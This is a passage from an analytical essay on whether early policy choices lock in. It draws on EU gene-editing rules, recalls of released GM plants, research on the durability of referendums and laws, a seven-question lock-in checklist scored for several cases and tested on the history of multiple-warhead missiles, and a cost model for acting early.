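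The new EU rules only partly make the shift that Parliament's press release describes, from judging plants by how breeders made them to judging them by their final genetic make-up (reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Breeders can use the new categories only if they edited the plant's own genes or moved genes between plants that can interbreed. A plant with a gene from an unrelated species stays under the old rules, however harmless it is. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* points out that edited farm animals and microorganisms do too. Lawmakers kept the 1990 category and added an exception to it, which is the kind of gradual change that Kathleen Thelen describes.

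The exception may be hard to reverse. Companies do not have to supply a test that detects category 1 plants, so if a later government wanted labels on food made from them, inspectors might be unable to tell that food from other food. Inspectors could still use the labels on seed bags and a public database of varieties, so food labelling would remain possible, but it will probably become more expensive as more farmers grow the plants. The European Commission also has to specify how companies prove that a plant belongs in category 1. Its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules those rules for early 2028, and Parliament or the governments can still object to them.

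American regulators had trouble with their definition too. USDA first proposed to rewrite its plant-pest rules in 2008 and finished in 2020, when it exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the new rules, and USDA returned to the old ones. This hurt American companies less than the 2018 ruling hurt European ones, because a plant outside USDA's definition can go ahead and one inside it has a fair chance of approval. An outdated definition is a bigger barrier to a technology when reviews usually end without a decision.

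### Whether a released plant can be recalled

One reason the 1990 directive gives for early control is that the effects of releasing organisms "may be irreversible". Whether they are depends greatly on the organism, as two American plants show.

StarLink maize contained an insecticidal protein that digested slowly, so experts suspected it might cause allergies. In 1998 the EPA licensed it for animal feed and industrial use only. In September 2000 campaigners found traces in taco shells. StarLink covered less than half a per cent of the American maize area, but grain elevators had mixed it with ordinary maize, and food companies recalled about 300 products. The manufacturer, Aventis, gave up its licence within weeks and bought back much of the harvest. Mills kept testing for StarLink until 2008, when federal agencies concluded that too little remained for testing to protect anyone. Government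 doctors examined people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was responsible.

Maize is about as easy to recall as a crop can be, because the kernels stay on the cob, the plant rarely survives without a farmer, and growers buy new hybrid seed every year. Getting StarLink maize out of the food supply still took eight years and a great deal of money, so the verdict on its removal is *narrowed*.

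Creeping bentgrass is a perennial with tiny seeds, windborne pollen and runners. In 2002 growers planted about 160 hectares of Scotts' glyphosate-tolerant variety in central Oregon under a USDA permit. EPA scientists detected its pollen up to 21 kilometres away, and a windstorm in August 2003 scattered the seed. María Zapiola and colleagues tested 585 bentgrass plants in and around the area in 2006, three years after production stopped, and found the added gene in 62% of them. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty and spent years trying to remove the grass. In 2010 people found it elsewhere in Oregon, near the Idaho border. USDA lifted its controls in 2017, after Scotts promised never to sell the plant.

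Chargaff's warning that nobody can recall a new form of life holds for an organism with a selective advantage, and glyphosate tolerance is an advantage only where people spray glyphosate. Irrigation managers sprayed it along their canals, where bentgrass grows well and few other weedkillers are allowed. The verdict on removing the tolerant bentgrass from Oregon is *closed* for practical purposes. An irreversible release is not necessarily a disaster, and the harm from this one has so far been modest, mainly clogged ditches and extra work.

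The directive addressed irreversibility by relaxing containment step by step, and only after the previous step had proved safe. This method is weaker for plants that spread easily, because an outdoor trial may itself release them into the wild. Bentgrass, for example, escaped from plantings that were still under permit.

### Countries that reversed course

Supporters of GM crops also made a window claim. They argued that a region that refused the technology early would lose its researchers and seed companies and never catch up.

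England had to apply the 2018 ruling on gene editing until Britain left the EU. In 2023 the UK Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, which exempts plants and animals from the GMO rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Its plant provisions took effect in November 2025. Britain's food regulator has also proposed speeding up ordinary GM approvals by using other countries' risk assessments, according to USDA's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025) for the United Kingdom. England may lose some of this freedom, since Britain agreed in 2025 to negotiate a food-trade deal that would involve following EU rules.

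Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012, shortly after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban stayed in place until October 2022, when the cabinet lifted it during a severe drought. Opponents sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal ordered a new halt while it heard their case.

Early approvals can also be overturned. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A and is meant to reduce blindness and death among malnourished children. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit at the request of farmers' and environmental groups, and told the government to stop planting until it had shown the rice was safe. The country's Supreme Court had stopped trials of a GM aubergine in 2015, then reversed its decision the next year.

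This evidence does not support the idea that early refusal is final. For gene-edited crops in the EU, the verdict is *narrowed*, with a delay of ten years if the new law applies on schedule. The verdict for ordinary GM crops is also *narrowed*, since companies can still apply for approval, but hardly any do. Monsanto, the maker of MON810, announced in 2013 that it would seek no new cultivation approvals because the EU was "effectively a conventional seed market", according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). Spain's GM maize area was about 137,000 hectares that year. Guerrero (2025), in the USDA report *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, puts it at almost 70,000 in 2025 and calls MON810 obsolete. She adds that few companies or universities run field trials in Spain because they see little chance of selling the result.

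### Why Europe's fields stayed closed

Public opposition affected governments' votes on GM crops. Mühlböck and Tosun found that between 2004 and 2014, ministers were less likely to support a GM crop when their voters worried more about the technology. Ministers from green parties were also more likely to vote no. Several countries changed position over the years.

But opposition seems to have faded faster than the policy has changed. In a 2010 EU survey, 66% of people said they worried about GMOs in food. In 2019, only 27% chose GM ingredients from a list of food concerns. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Any fall in concern did not lead to new approvals for cultivation.

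So little GM food is on sale because of retailers' policies. EU law requires a label on food made from GM crops, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate them. Most food manufacturers in Spain removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, Guerrero reports. Europe's livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya. Non-GM feed cost about €40 a tonne more under long-term contracts, according to industry figures the Commission cited in 2015. The public therefore buys very little GM food but a great deal of meat from animals raised on GM feed, and its dislike of GM crops affected the market mainly where a label made it easy to act on.

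The split between importing GM feed and growing GM crops also shows the effect of organised interests. Livestock farmers depend on imported protein, so late import approvals bring loud complaints. Cultivation has no comparable lobby. MON810 is useful only where the corn borer, a caterpillar, is a serious pest, chiefly in Spain's Ebro valley, and the seed companies that wanted more approvals gave up. As each company left, fewer people had a reason to press for further approvals, which fits Paul Pierson's account of increasing returns in politics.

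Comparing England with the EU shows the effect of legal form most clearly. England inherited the EU's definition, and its supermarkets had been among the first to drop GM ingredients. Once it needed only a simple majority in one parliament, it changed the rules on gene editing within five years of the ruling. The EU, which needed the support of governments representing 65% of its population, took eight years. Yet British farmers still grow no GM crops commercially, even outside the EU's voting system. This suggests that the voting rule is a minor reason why ordinary GM crops stayed out, and that weak demand from shops and farmers matters more. For edited crops, which face less opposition, the old definition and the high voting threshold caused most of the delay.

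From July 2028, European shops will be able to sell food from category 1 plants without a label. If retailers stock it without comment, the label probably mattered more than the technology. If they demand guarantees from suppliers, as they did in the late 1990s, public opposition was stronger than recent surveys suggest.

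## How long laws last once passed

Five cases are too few to show how often early choices last. People remember internet standards, CFCs, recombinant DNA, nuclear test bans and GM crops partly because somebody kept fighting over them, and most laws get no such attention. Researchers need hundreds of examples, including many obscure ones, to find out how long a law typically survives and how often a defeated proposal comes back.

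The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900 and summarised the results in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023).

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Freitas-Groff compared only ballot measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. Comparing all approved measures with all rejected ones would be misleading, because a measure that wins 70% of the vote is more likely than one that wins 30% to have become law by another route. Measures with 50.5% and 49.5% have almost the same support, and the weather or another contest on the ballot may have decided which of them won. If the later histories of narrow winners and narrow losers differ greatly, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because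 they look for a jump in the outcome at the threshold.

The method fails if someone can push results just over the threshold, because narrow winners would then differ from narrow losers in other ways. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on preserving land and found no suspicious cluster of results near the threshold. They also tried a more traditional comparison of towns that passed and failed measures, and the two methods' results differed by a factor of about ten.

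In Freitas-Groff's data, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed are in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Most of the failed measures that were adopted later were adopted within the first few years or decades, after which the numbers levelled off. Stanford IRISS, which funded the research, reports that he found a similar pattern in much smaller samples of referendums abroad and laws before Congress. The hundred-year figure must come from measures voted on in the first quarter of the twentieth century, since no later ones are old enough.

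Of 100 such measures, about 80 would be law a century later if they all passed, and about 40 if they all failed. The vote therefore decides the outcome for at least 40 of them. If no measure does better by losing, the vote decides only those 40, while another 40 would be law either way and the remaining 20 would not be law in either case. The vote could decide as many as 80 outcomes if 60 measures would be law only if they passed and the other 20 only if they failed, perhaps because defeat led supporters to write a better version.

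A campaigner who says "now or never" about a measure like these is therefore exaggerating. Losing halves the chance that the policy will be law in a hundred years, but it leaves that chance at 40%.

Funders deciding whether to pay for a campaign had typically assumed that passing a policy was worth about five extra years of having it in place. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is at least 100 years. He estimates that the gap between policies that passed and those that failed halves in about 50 years, then closes more slowly. About 40 percentage points remain after a century, compared with 25 if the gap had kept halving every 50 years.

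Part of Freitas-Groff's 100-year average is extrapolation. The gap starts at 100 points and ends near 40, so on his figures the first century accounts for roughly 40 to 60 extra years, and the rest must come from a period nobody has observed. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, objected that funders may deliberately use a short period to allow for benefits that fade or that other policies would have supplied. Freitas-Groff accepted that 50 to 100 years might be reasonable, but still thought that five or ten was too low by an order of magnitude.

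His estimates apply most directly to close votes. In a simulation he added to a later version of the paper, the effect after a century is about 25% smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because more of them would have passed eventually anyway. Getting a policy proposed at all seems to matter more than winning a particular vote. He estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points if nobody would otherwise have proposed it, compared with the usual 40. The usual figure is lower because supporters of many narrowly defeated policies try again.

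### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop thinking about the issue. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then gradually returns to normal, and few people will spend time or money on repealing a measure that passed or reviving one that failed. This would explain why most revivals of narrowly defeated measures happen early.

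It also fits the finding that the effect of passing was weaker for measures that directly affected more people and for those that had received more news coverage before the election cycle. He found no such difference for measures with a bigger overall impact, whether he measured impact by his own five-point rating or by official cost forecasts. The results were similar across topics and political leanings.

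He found no evidence that people change their minds once a policy is in place, or that policies build support over time. This is some evidence against Pierson's argument that increasing returns are especially strong in politics, but it doesn't refute it. An average over hundreds of measures can hide a few that create powerful beneficiaries, and others may create opponents. Still, a law's survival for decades is weak evidence that anyone has come to support it.

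People may never have tried to change a rule that persists in this way, so its persistence is not quite lock-in. The five cases attracted organised campaigns for decades, so if this explanation is right, they probably make early choices look easier to revise than they usually are.

In 2025 Missouri repealed a paid sick leave requirement and parts of a minimum wage increase, both of which voters had approved in November 2024 (Kutner 2025, *Mo. Paid Leave Rollback Shows Wage Ballot Measure Limits*). Attention to the rules had not faded, and they affected a great many workers and employers, but the legislature could overturn them by ordinary law.

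### Trying again, and settling for less

Gill and colleagues studied 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012, mostly on borrowing or raising taxes to buy open space. Over the next five years, towns where a measure had narrowly failed held an average of 0.47 more referendums than towns where one had narrowly passed, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the losing towns try again and more than a quarter succeed. This is slightly imprecise, because both numbers are differences from the winning towns, some of which also held further votes.

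If about a quarter of narrow defeats are reversed within five years, Freitas-Groff's figure of just under 40% after a century looks plausible, though the two studies cover different kinds of policy. Large defeats can be reversed too. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in 1959 and approved it by about the same margin in 1971.

But on average, the losing towns' total funding for conservation never caught up with that of towns that had won the first time. Among towns that held more than one vote, those that lost the first also cut the amount they asked for by about 40% relative to those that won. The cut was smaller and less certain among towns where the first vote had been close. A later vote may also come too late to save a farm whose owner has already sold it to a builder.

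Some policies can pass in stronger or weaker forms. Freitas-Groff noticed that when a tax proposal or a bill in Congress fails, a weaker version often passes later. The effect of the first vote might then disappear if one looks only at whether some version of the policy is in place. Supporters who lose a vote on a fine or a reporting deadline can come back with a smaller fine or a later deadline, so the first defeat may affect how strong the eventual rule is more than whether it exists. Yes-or-no policies leave less room for such compromises.

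### Repeal and amendment in Washington

Studies of federal law find more change than the referendum figures suggest. The political scientists Christopher Berry and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance each year of being altered or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. Over ten years, that comes to 34% to 40% of programmes altered or ended, including about 10% ended. Older programmes were less likely to be altered or ended.

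Howell thinks older programmes are safer partly because interest groups and officials have had time to organise in their defence, which is close to Pierson's view. The fall in risk with age doesn't establish this by itself. Suppose half of all programmes have a constant 8% risk of ending each year and the other half a constant 1% risk. The average risk starts at 4.5%. After 20 years most of the vulnerable programmes have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.3%, although no programme has become safer.

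Berry and Howell also found more cuts when control of Congress passed to the other party. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), who compiled major repeals over more than 130 years, found that repeals peak when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. Even then, repeal can fail. Republicans tried for seven years to repeal the 2010 health insurance law and fell short even in 2017, when they controlled both houses and the presidency.

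Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major American laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. This contradicts the common advice to seek broad support to make a law last. However, their measure counts any amendment against a law's durability, even one that strengthens the law. Frequent amendment is not necessarily bad for a law's supporters, because a compromise that Congress keeps adjusting may serve them better than a partisan law that nobody can change.

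Government agencies are also less permanent than their reputation suggests. *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (Lewis, 2002) points out that earlier counts left out agencies outside cabinet departments, such as regulatory commissions, and so may have understated the death rate. Among American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk of termination did not simply fall with age. Politicians seem to need time to learn how an agency performs before they close it.

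These federal studies measure how often laws change, but none of them follows the programmes that Congress turned down, so they can't show how much passage itself mattered. Freitas-Groff's work on proposals that narrowly failed provides that comparison, though mainly for state referendums.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If laws last mainly because people stop paying attention, an expiry date should help, since it forces the legislature to review the law. Negotiators may also reject a rule they would accept for now, because it will stay in force by default and they fear being unable to get rid of it later. In a game-theoretic model of repeated voting, an automatic sunset removes that fear and so improves the result under fairly mild conditions.

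The record in practice is mixed:

- *Surveillance.* Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, and they finally lapsed in March 2020.
- *Guns.* A federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it was passed, and Congress has not restored it.
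- *Taxes.* The income tax cuts of 2017 were due to end after 2025. Congress made most of them permanent that July.
- *State agencies.* In Texas, most agencies close unless the legislature renews them, usually every 12 years. Since 1977 it has abolished roughly 40 outright and merged or transferred about 50 more, but it has kept the large majority.

When a law expires, the activity it authorised doesn't always stop. Congress authorises funding for many federal programmes for only a few years. In 2024 it gave more than $500 billion to programmes whose authorisation had run out.

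These examples don't show how often laws in general are renewed, because laws with sunsets aren't typical. Legislators tend to add a sunset where they disagree or where an expiry date makes the cost look smaller. The examples do suggest that renewal is common where a law has organised users, such as investigators or taxpayers, and that opponents can win by doing nothing when supporters lack the votes to renew. A sunset is therefore risky for anyone who wants a safety rule to last. If attention has faded by the deadline, a rule that would otherwise have stayed in force can lapse.

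A 2025 bill in Congress would require every federal agency to justify its existence periodically. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* supports the bill, arguing that the tendency of government programmes to endure "remains unchecked". Berry and Howell's counts suggest that "unchecked" is too strong.

### Survival on paper

These figures all measure whether a rule is in force, but a rule can stay in force while losing much of its effect. Galvin and Hacker describe "policy drift", in which a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances. The American federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while prices rose by about half. A dataset of legal survival would count it as unchanged, though it had lost about a third of its purchasing power.

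Freitas-Groff tried to account for obsolete policies by excluding them. This increased the estimated effect of passing a policy, because legislatures often repeal obsolete ones. He also warned that a policy may stop mattering long before anyone repeals it, for example if AI transforms society. He suggested that technological change might limit the value of a policy more than politics does.

Rules about technology are probably more prone to this than most of the state measures in his sample. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, Congress assumed that people had abandoned any email left on a provider's server for more than 180 days, and let investigators obtain it without a search warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant, and the Justice Department changed its practice. The 180-day rule was still in the statute in 2025.

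When officials do keep a technical rule up to date, they can revise it very quickly. In 1996 the United States required a licence to export computers to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia if the computers could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 it had raised the limit to 190 billion, about 27 times as high, because ordinary computers kept reaching the old limit.

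## Indicators of lock-in drawn from the cases

American officials could raise the limit on computer exports largely by themselves, while changing the 180-day email rule took an act of Congress. Anyone who read the two rules when they were new could have guessed which would change sooner. The five cases suggest seven questions of this kind, which an outsider can answer from public documents while a choice is still recent:

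1. Can anyone recall the harm or the artefact? A network operator can delete old software, but nobody can collect CFCs from the stratosphere.
2. How many actors must move together? A refrigerator maker could give up CFCs alone. A network that gave up IPv4 alone would have lost contact with most of the others.
3. Does the revision rule let one party block a change? Any of three governments can veto an amendment to the 1963 test-ban treaty.
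4. What is the default outcome? If the London ozone talks had failed in 1990, the cuts agreed in 1987 would have gone ahead anyway.
5. Who has come to depend on the choice? After 1963 the American weapons laboratories hired people on the assumption that underground tests would continue.
6. Does a partial fix remove the pressure for a full one? Address translation let the internet grow without IPv6.
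7. Does the rule leave people free to gather the evidence that could change it? Europe's stalled approvals have discouraged field trials of GM crops.

The default can help one side and hurt the other. In the argument over recombinant DNA, it suited the critics and frustrated the scientists. An assessor therefore has to name the desired outcome before judging whether the default helps or hurts.

The effect of a partial fix is the hardest indicator to judge early. It helps to ask whether the fix would satisfy the people pushing for the full change. Moving tests underground dealt with the fallout that had worried parents, and imports give Europe's livestock farmers the GM feed they need. The American ban on CFC spray cans also eased some of the pressure, but ozone loss continued and scientists kept measuring it.

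### Scores for the five cases

A score of 0 means that the answer is hardly an obstacle to the outcome at the top of the column, 1 that it is some obstacle, and 2 that it is a serious one. The scores describe the situation soon after the early choice: the mid-1990s for IPv4, 1987 for CFCs, 1976 for recombinant DNA, 1963 for test bans, and the years after 2003 for GM crops. The total leaves out recall, which matters in a different way.

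| | IPv4: longer addresses for everyone | CFCs: an end to production | Recombinant DNA: looser rules | Test bans: a ban on all tests | EU crops: approval of new GM varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One party can block | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Default | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dependence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial fix | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
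| Evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total without recall | 8 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Verdict | Narrowed | Stayed open | Narrowed to 1978, then stayed open | Narrowed | Narrowed |

Several of these scores are debatable. One government can't block a GM crop in the EU, for example, but a minority of governments can, so the score is 1. NIH could change its own guidelines, but in 1976 it had no agreed procedure for doing so, which meant opponents could hold up a revision.

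The totals separate the two windows that ended up open from the three that narrowed, but only one individual question, the one about partial fixes, sorts all five cases correctly. Some of the others are poor guides. Whole industries depended on CFCs, but they switched once they had substitutes. An unfavourable default is a more reliable sign of trouble, but NIH had one and still loosened its rules repeatedly after it gained a revision procedure. This suggests that a default matters mainly where agreement is hard to reach.

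Recall is a poor guide to whether people can change a policy. CFCs have the highest score for it, and governments still ended production. It is more useful for identifying the windows that closed. Seven outcomes closed, counting the 1945 memorandum and the secrecy of recorded internet traffic. Six closed because of something nobody could take back: the knowledge that an atomic bomb works, the recordings themselves, the gas in the stratosphere, the results of nuclear tests and, in two cases, genes in the open environment. The seventh, OSI, the official rival to the internet's protocols, lost because most users preferred what they already had.

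An advocate who claims that change will never be possible after a window closes should be able to point to something that cannot be recovered. If the obstacle is a voting rule or a lobby, the evidence usually supports only the weaker claim that change will come later and be harder to achieve.

### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to stop relying on forecasts and prefer choices that people can undo. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. He regarded three pieces of advice as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open.

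Genus and Stirling describe several of Collingridge's more specific remedies. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and options with low fixed costs where nobody knows the cost of correcting a mistake. He also warned against what he called the hedging circle, in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers then use more electricity, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast.

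The seven questions overlap with much of his advice. Those about recall and evidence correspond to ease of correction, and those about the number of actors and the extent of dependence correspond to what he called entrenchment. But the cases are evidence against two parts of his advice.

Collingridge wanted decisions to proceed in small steps and thought people should avoid decisions that can't. Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, but they can also stop too soon if the first one satisfies the coalition that wanted the rest. The partial test ban still allowed underground explosions, and eleven years passed before a treaty to limit them was signed.

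He also thought that learning by trial and error needs rival interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes may well prevent a rash commitment, but they also prevent its correction once it is made, as the 44 countries on the test-ban list have shown since 1996. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much of it is worth buying. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring the smog that cars would cause. If a problem is urgent enough, it may also be reasonable to accept a rigid solution. Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing what will happen to it. The cases partly support him, since an outsider can read a treaty's amendment clause on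 the day the treaty is signed. But Croy is right that this doesn't show how much flexibility is worth, which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge on different grounds. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but he never explained how to identify them or how they could win influence against more powerful groups, and he wrote little about institutions. Asking about vetoes and defaults fills part of the gap on institutions. The other gap remains, because asking about dependence identifies organised interests such as laboratories and seed companies but misses people who don't yet know they have a stake, such as those who will get skin cancer around 2060 from exposure decades earlier.

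Their paper also gives reasons to look closely at who gathers the evidence. Funding may favour one side's experts, secrecy rules may protect key facts from criticism, and a single authority may dominate a field. In the 1930s the leading expert on lead in the environment, Robert Kehoe, produced findings that led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Even when a rule permits research, people with an interest in the result can end up conducting the decisive studies.

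The questions leave out competence too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* breaks the ability to control a risk into technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. The seven questions deal mostly with authority and support, so a government could score well on all of them and still have nobody who knows how to write or enforce the rule.

### A test on multiple-warhead missiles

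The failure to ban missiles with multiple warheads can serve as a test of the seven questions, because none of them came from it. This technology, called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to separate targets.

MIRVs give an advantage to the side that fires first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all 1,000 silos takes 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With eight warheads per missile, it takes 250 missiles, and the attacker still has 750 left.

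The United States began flight tests in August 1968. Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the United States had carried out seven by June 1969 and planned 21 more in the following year. The schedule mattered because each side could use satellites and radar to check from a distance whether the other was obeying a ban on testing. Once the missiles worked, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads one carried. Enforcing a ban on deployment would have required inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

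Several people argued that the window to act was closing. In June 1969, 45 members of Congress warned that once MIRV testing was complete and large-scale missile defences were going up, "the nuclear genie will be out of the bottle". The American government knew the risk, because its arms control agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978. Gerard Smith, who ran the agency, proposed that both sides stop where they were, but President Nixon forbade him to make the proposal to the Soviet Union.

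On what people knew in mid-1969, a ban scores 2 for recall, because nobody can unlearn the results of a test. It scores 9 on the other six questions:

- Two governments had to move together (1).
- Either could block an agreement (2).
- Testing would continue by default (2).
- The armed forces wanted the weapon but had not yet deployed it (1).
- A limit on the number of missiles could pass for arms control (2).
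- Evidence about compliance would soon be harder to collect (1).

The total falls between the totals for GM crops and test bans, so the prediction is that preventing the technology would become impossible and a later ban would be difficult but not hopeless.

Events fit that prediction quite well. In April 1970 the American negotiators offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and insisted on inspections that the White House expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each side's proposal allowed the step that side still needed to take. That June John McCloy, the chairman of the president's advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon that he doubted a ban "would be negotiable at a later date" if it dropped out of the main package.

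The United States finished testing that summer. A ban on test flights would then have kept the technology only from the Soviet Union, so Moscow would no longer accept one. The window for a ban that both governments could accept and check had closed when the first of them finished testing, less than a year after formal talks began. Using the date when both had the weapon would place the closing too late.

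The agreement of May 1972 capped missile launchers but not warheads, although Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons uncontrolled would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A companion treaty restricted missile defences, which had been a major public reason for building MIRVs, but deployment continued. People who depend on a choice can often find a new reason for it when the old one disappears. In this case, as Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) explains, the administration also saw MIRVs as an inexpensive answer to the growing number of Soviet missiles.

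The Soviet Union began its own MIRV tests in 1973 and deployment in 1974. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tried to get Soviet tests on land-based missiles frozen while the Americans kept theirs. He privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRV launchers each.

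The United States and Russia came much closer to a ban in January 1993, when they signed START II, which would have prohibited multiple warheads on land-based missiles. By then both countries had accepted on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 on condition that the United States approve a set of agreements on missile defence, but Congress never voted on the whole package. The United States left the missile defence treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since the treaty had never taken effect.

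The window for preventing MIRVs *closed*, and the window for banning them later *narrowed*. McCloy was too pessimistic about whether governments could negotiate a ban, but they took more than twenty years to do so, and it never entered into force.

Removing warheads from missiles does not remove the knowledge of how to put them back. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that all 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry a single warhead, but about half of them could carry three. After the last treaty limit expired in February 2026, the US Air Force said it was ready to load more if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) notes that Russia is fielding a new medium-range missile that can carry several warheads. President Trump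 pressed for talks on nuclear cuts at a summit in Shenzhen in November, but *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) rated the prospects as low.

The missile talks were a fairly easy test because they involved two of the governments that negotiated the test bans and the same disputes over inspection. A success here therefore counts for less than one in food safety or banking would.

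The seven questions also can't show whether an early ban was ever possible. Kieninger thinks Nixon's first months in office were a unique opportunity, but concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal. William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the 1972 talks, but he doubted that the White House could have forced a ban through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. As in 1945, it is much easier to establish that agreement was difficult later than that it was possible earlier.

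### Hindsight, fame and small numbers

Anyone who scores these cases in 2026 knows how they ended, and that knowledge is bound to affect the scores. EU crops scored three points higher in total than recombinant DNA, but a scorer who differed by one point on three answers could erase that gap.

Participants' later accounts are not a reliable correction for hindsight. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk replies that he and the other main participants knew the consequences perfectly well. In 1983 Kissinger wrote that the Soviet side had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) finds this claim a bit disingenuous, and Kieninger's evidence indicates that Nixon had stopped his delegation from raising the subject. Kissinger also remarked, in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that "missed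 opportunities can never be proved". He had a point, but a warning written in 1969 is much better evidence of what people could have known than a memoir.

All five cases are famous, which probably makes early choices look easier to revise than they are, as the referendum research suggested. But choosing famous cases also leaves out forgotten warnings that came to nothing, which makes claims that a window is closing look more reliable than they are. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, and five cases can't show how often windows close.

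With so few cases, a question may also seem informative by luck. A question that had nothing to do with lock-in and ranked the five cases at random would have a 1 in 10 chance of putting the two open windows below the three narrowed ones. If all seven questions were useless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would sort the cases this way is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The success of the question about partial fixes is therefore weak evidence by itself. I would still take that question seriously because people at the time described the mechanism. The engineers who proposed address translation warned that it was unsuitable as a long-term solution, and Smith predicted what a treaty limited to launchers would do.

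A better test would ask several people to score unfamiliar cases separately, from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Until then, the seven questions are best used as a checklist. A total of 8 doesn't mean a window has an 80% chance of narrowing.

### When acting early pays

A high score shows that a later change would be difficult. It doesn't show that acting now is worth the cost. Suppose that acting now costs C and prevents the harm. If people wait, they find out whether the harm is real, which has probability p. If it is real, there is a chance q that the window has closed, in which case they lose H. Otherwise they act then, at the same cost C. So

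cost of acting now = C

cost of waiting = p × [q × H + (1 − q) × C]

Acting now is the better choice when

q > C × (1 − p) / (p × (H − C))

With C = 10, H = 100 and p = 0.3, the threshold is 7/27, or about 26%. Someone who thinks the window has a 40% chance of closing should act, and someone who thinks it has a 10% chance should wait.

This version leaves out the possibility that an early rule turns out to be unnecessary and stays in force anyway. Let s be the chance that an unneeded rule sticks, and K the further cost if it does. The threshold becomes

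q > (1 − p) × (C + s × K) / (p × (H − C))

If s is 0.5 and K is 10, it rises to 10.5/27, or about 0.39. The thresholds also depend heavily on how likely the harm is:

| Chance that the harm is real | Act now if q exceeds | Same, if an unneeded rule may stick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Never |
| 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 30% | 26% | 39% |
| 50% | 11% | 17% |

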